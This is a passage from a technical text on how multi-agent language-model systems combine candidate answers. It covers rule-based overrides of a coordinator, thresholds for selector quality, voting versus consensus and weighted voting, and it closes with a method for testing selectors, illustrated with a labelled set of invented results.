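A system can also let the model decide first and overrule it afterwards. In *DarkForest* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026), three agents answer independently. A program extracts each agent's answer and stated confidence, groups matching answers, and then estimates how likely each answer is to be correct.

The estimate starts from a score for each answer *z*:

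*s*(*z*) = *R* × Σ *α*ᵢ *ρ*ᵢ *δ*ᵢ (0.5 + *c*ᵢ)

The sum covers the agents that gave the answer. For agent *i*, *α*ᵢ is its past accuracy and *c*ᵢ is its confidence, from 0 to 1. The factor *ρ*ᵢ reduces the weight of badly formatted responses, and *δ*ᵢ reduces the weight of agents whose answers tend to match another agent's. *R* is how often an answer has been correct when this group of agents agreed on it. Dividing each score by the total gives the estimated probabilities. For each benchmark, Li and colleagues set these values using 50 to 114 questions with known answers.

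A model called the coordinator receives the question, the candidate answers, the agents that support each one, their confidence and the estimated probabilities. By default, it doesn't see the agents' full reasoning. It can choose a candidate or write a corrected answer. The system then replaces the coordinator's answer with the most probable candidate if at least *k* agents support that candidate, its probability reaches a threshold of about two thirds, and it leads the next candidate by a set margin. The margin was 0.25 for the mathematics benchmark MATH and 0.20 for LegalBench, which tests legal reasoning.

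Suppose two agents answer "Doha" and one answers "Dubai". Each agent has been right 60 percent of the time and reports a confidence of 0.8, and no reductions apply for format or correlation. If the pair has been right 80 percent of the time when it agreed, and the third agent 40 percent of the time when it stood alone, Doha scores 0.8 × 2 × 0.6 × 1.3 = 1.248 and Dubai scores 0.4 × 0.6 × 1.3 = 0.312. Doha therefore has a probability of 0.80 and a lead of 0.60. If *k* is 2 and the coordinator chooses Dubai, the system restores Doha.

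If the answers were reversed, the same calculation would replace a correct "Doha" with "Dubai". The override protects well-supported answers when the coordinator is misled, but it also prevents the coordinator from correcting popular mistakes.

At a threshold of two thirds, the margin condition has no effect, because a candidate with a probability of 0.66 leads any rival by at least 0.32, which exceeds both margins. When only two answers compete, a lead of 0.25 requires a probability of at least 0.625, which helps to explain why lowering the threshold to 0.50 didn't change the accuracy on either benchmark.

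The next table compares DarkForest with a vote over the same three answers and with a multi-round debate. The last column gives the highest score among all the methods Li and colleagues compared with DarkForest.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Debate | DarkForest | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 71.8% | 57.4% | 76.8% | 71.8% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.0% | 64.0% | 84.0% | 86.0% |
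| MMLU-Pro | 53.0% | 55.9% | 58.4% | 55.9% |
| GPQA | 40.4% | 35.9% | 39.9% | 40.4% |
| FinQA (finance) | 6.3% | 3.7% | 15.7% | 16.0% |
| LegalBench | 65.0% | 57.6% | 68.0% | 69.0% |

Much of DarkForest's gain came from learning which agents to trust. On MATH, weighting the agents by their past accuracy was enough to reach 76.8 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a weighted vote scored 56.4 percent, which accounts for more than half of DarkForest's lead over the ordinary vote.

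The coordinator contributed less to accuracy than the override did. Reporting the most probable candidate without a coordinator left accuracy unchanged on MATH and lowered it by 0.8 points on LegalBench. Keeping the coordinator but removing the override lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on MATH and 2.4 points on LegalBench. The override replaced the coordinator's answer on 69 of the 500 MATH questions, and Li and colleagues count 16 of those replacements as wrong.

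The same paper also tested whether the coordinator should see the full reasoning. On GPQA, accuracy was 40.0 percent with the standard summary and 36.7 percent with complete responses. This result bears most directly on whether detail misleads a coordinator, but it is weak evidence. The percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of questions out of the 198 in the main test. They would for a sample of 30, in which case the difference is one question.

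### When varied candidates begin to help

Both systems limit a selector's power over a given set of candidates, but a developer also decides how varied those candidates should be. Maryanskyy derives the selection bottleneck, the threshold of selector quality mentioned earlier, above which a diverse team outperforms several copies of one strong model.

Let *M* be the average quality of the diverse team's candidates and *O* the average quality of its best candidate on each question. If quality means correctness, *M* is the accuracy of a randomly chosen candidate and *O* is oracle accuracy. The selector's quality, *s*, is the share of the gap between them that it captures, so 0 is no better than a random choice and 1 is perfect. The expected quality of the output is then

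*Q* = *M* + *s*(*O* − *M*).

Suppose the strong model has quality *μ*, which lies between *M* and *O*, and its copies are so similar that choosing among them gains nothing. The diverse team is better when *M* + *s*(*O* − *M*) > *μ*. Solving for *s* gives the threshold:

*s*\* = (*μ* − *M*)/(*O* − *M*).

For example, the strong model might be right on 70 percent of questions. The diverse team's candidates might be right on 60 percent on average, with at least one of them right on 85 percent. The threshold is then (70 − 60)/(85 − 60) = 0.4. With the diverse team, a selector with *s* = 0.6 would reach 75 percent accuracy, and one with *s* = 0.2 would reach only 65 percent. If detailed wrong answers mislead a selector into doing worse than random choice, *s* is negative. At *s* = −0.2, accuracy would be 55 percent.

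The assumption that copies of one model offer nothing to choose between is doubtful for questions with definite answers. Ji and colleagues took all eight candidates in their ranking experiments from one model, yet the judge's top choice was far more accurate than a random candidate. If the copies in the example had an oracle accuracy of 78 percent, the diverse team would be better only if 60 + 25*s* > 70 + 8*s*, or *s* > 0.59.

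The selector's quality may also change with the team. Adding a model that writes fluent but wrong explanations could raise oracle accuracy and lower *s* at the same time. A developer therefore has to measure *s* on the candidates the selector will receive.

Maryanskyy tested the idea with teams of three agents on 42 open-ended tasks, including programming, ethics and summarisation. Judges compared each team's output with a single answer from Claude Opus. Originally, the judges that chose a team's output also scored it, so Maryanskyy repeated the scoring with independent judges. A win rate of 50 percent means the team had no advantage over the single answer.

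| Team and method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Three different models, judges select | 81.0% | 61.1% |
| Three copies of Opus, judges select | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| Three different models, agents vote | 49.6% | 50.6% |
| Three different models, one model synthesises | 17.9% | 31.2% |

Independent scoring left the order of the methods much the same but removed almost two thirds of the selected team's advantage. The scores also reflect preference rather than correctness, so a detailed but wrong answer that appealed to both groups of judges would count as a success. The threshold was about 0.57 in an earlier pilot with eight tasks, but under the formula it depends on the models and tasks, so other developers cannot simply adopt that value.

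### Voting, consensus and weights

If measurement shows that a single judge is too unreliable, the agents can decide together. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this with three agents. Under voting, the agents usually discussed the question for three rounds, wrote final answers and voted on them. The voting prompt listed the answers without their explanations. Under consensus, the discussion ended once enough agents agreed with the current answer. The table gives average scores for Llama 3 models of two sizes, excluding one form of voting that often ended in ties.

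| Benchmark | 8B, voting | 8B, consensus | 70B, voting | 70B, consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
| GPQA | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (several facts) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for knowledge questions and voting for reasoning. Their results with the larger model only partly support this advice. Voting led by 26 points on MuSR with the smaller model, apparently because that model failed to follow the instructions under consensus, and the lead disappeared with the larger model. Voting kept a clear advantage only on SQuAD 2.0, where consensus did better on the questions that had no answer in the text.

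They also observed that plausible answers with some false statements can easily trick the voters. They suggest that consensus catches such errors because several agents have to check the same answer. The scores do not test this explanation, and agents that tend to agree with one another may all approve a false statement.

In one of their side experiments, agents challenged a final answer less often when they could see the discussion behind it, which suggests that discussion can reduce scrutiny. On StrategyQA, the challenge rate fell by 60 percent. But challenging the answers did not improve them, so it is unclear whether more challenges would have helped. Accuracy on StrategyQA rose by 7.4 points on average when the agents worked more independently, with each writing its own first answer and then seeing only the others' solutions from the previous round.

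A vote can also take account of differences between models without reading any rationale. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that if models make independent errors, the best weight for a model with accuracy *x* on a question with *K* options is

*w* = ln[(*K* − 1)*x*/(1 − *x*)].

With two options, a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of about 2.20, and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. The stronger model therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones but not six.

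These weights require known accuracies. A developer without an answer key can use Ai and colleagues' method, which relies on correlations between the models' answers. Suppose models A and B are always right, and models C and D guess between two options. On one question, A and B answer "Doha" and C and D answer "Dubai", so an ordinary vote is tied. On earlier questions, A and B always agreed with each other, while C and D each agreed with every other model only half the time.

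The method, called Inverse Surprising Popularity, compares the number of votes each answer received with a predicted number. For each model, it supposes that one of the other models had given the opposite answer, looks up how often the first model would then say "Doha", and averages this frequency over all the other models. For A, the frequency is 0 when B's answer is reversed and one half when C's or D's is, an average of one third. B's average is also one third, and C and D average one half each. These averages add up to 1.67 predicted votes for Doha, which leaves 2.33 for Dubai. Each answer received two votes, so Doha wins because it received more than predicted.

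The method works here because A and B agree only when both are right. If C and D had learned the same misconception and always agreed too, their agreement would look just as valuable, and the tie would return. Ai and colleagues extend their proof to questions of varying difficulty, but still assume that the models' errors are independent on each question. Althoubi's finding that wrong answers often match makes this assumption doubtful. DarkForest avoids some of this problem by learning which groups of agents are reliable when they agree, but it needs questions with known answers to do so.

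The measured gains were small. With four models that included GPT-4o, the correlation method scored 90.0 percent on MMLU, compared with 89.3 percent for an ordinary vote. Estimating the models' accuracies from their correlations and then applying the weights gave 90.4 percent. The best single model scored 91.0 percent, so a developer who could identify it would have done better using it alone.

### Testing a selector before using it

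Since the best rule depends on the models and the questions, a designer has to test the options. Zhang and colleagues recommend recording the default answer that a judge must beat, the evidence it needs to do so, and how often its changes help or harm. A fuller procedure could have five steps:

1. Collect questions with known answers that resemble those the system will receive. Store several candidates for each, and reserve some of the questions for a final test. Record oracle accuracy and how often the majority is right.
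2. Apply each selection rule to the same candidates, including a random choice, a majority vote, a judge with full authority and a judge with limits. Have the selector also answer the questions without seeing any candidates. If it does equally well alone, the candidates' reasoning adds nothing.
3. Count corrected and spoiled answers separately. If a rule spoils none of *n* correct majorities, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* when *n* is large. Showing that it is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 correct majorities.
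4. Swap short and detailed rationales between the correct and wrong answers, while keeping the answers themselves fixed.
5. Choose the rule and its thresholds on the first set of questions, then report the results on the reserved set. Repeat the test whenever the models change.

The swap in the fourth step needs a short and a detailed rationale for each answer. Every rationale must argue for the answer it accompanies, unlike in the swaps by Ji and colleagues. The number of candidates supporting each answer stays the same, and each answer appears first equally often. The table shows invented results for 200 questions, each with one correct and one wrong candidate.

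| Rationale for the correct answer | Rationale for the wrong answer | Wrong answer chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 24 |
| Detailed | Short | 16 |
| Short | Detailed | 52 |
| Detailed | Detailed | 28 |

Moving the detail from the correct answer to the wrong one raises the number of errors from 16 to 52, or by 18 percentage points. If this increase reflects 44 new errors and 8 corrections, its 95 percent interval is roughly 11 to 25 points. Running each prompt twice would show how many verdicts change by chance, but those changes should be about equal in both directions.

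Some of the 18 points come from losing useful evidence for the correct answer. The effect of adding detail to the wrong answer alone is 14 points, the difference between the first and third rows. The selector makes only four more errors when both answers have detailed rationales than when both have short ones. With these results, a designer could keep the rationales and require a full one from every candidate. If the last row showed many errors, the designer would have reason to withhold the rationales or to let the selector overrule the majority only with outside evidence.
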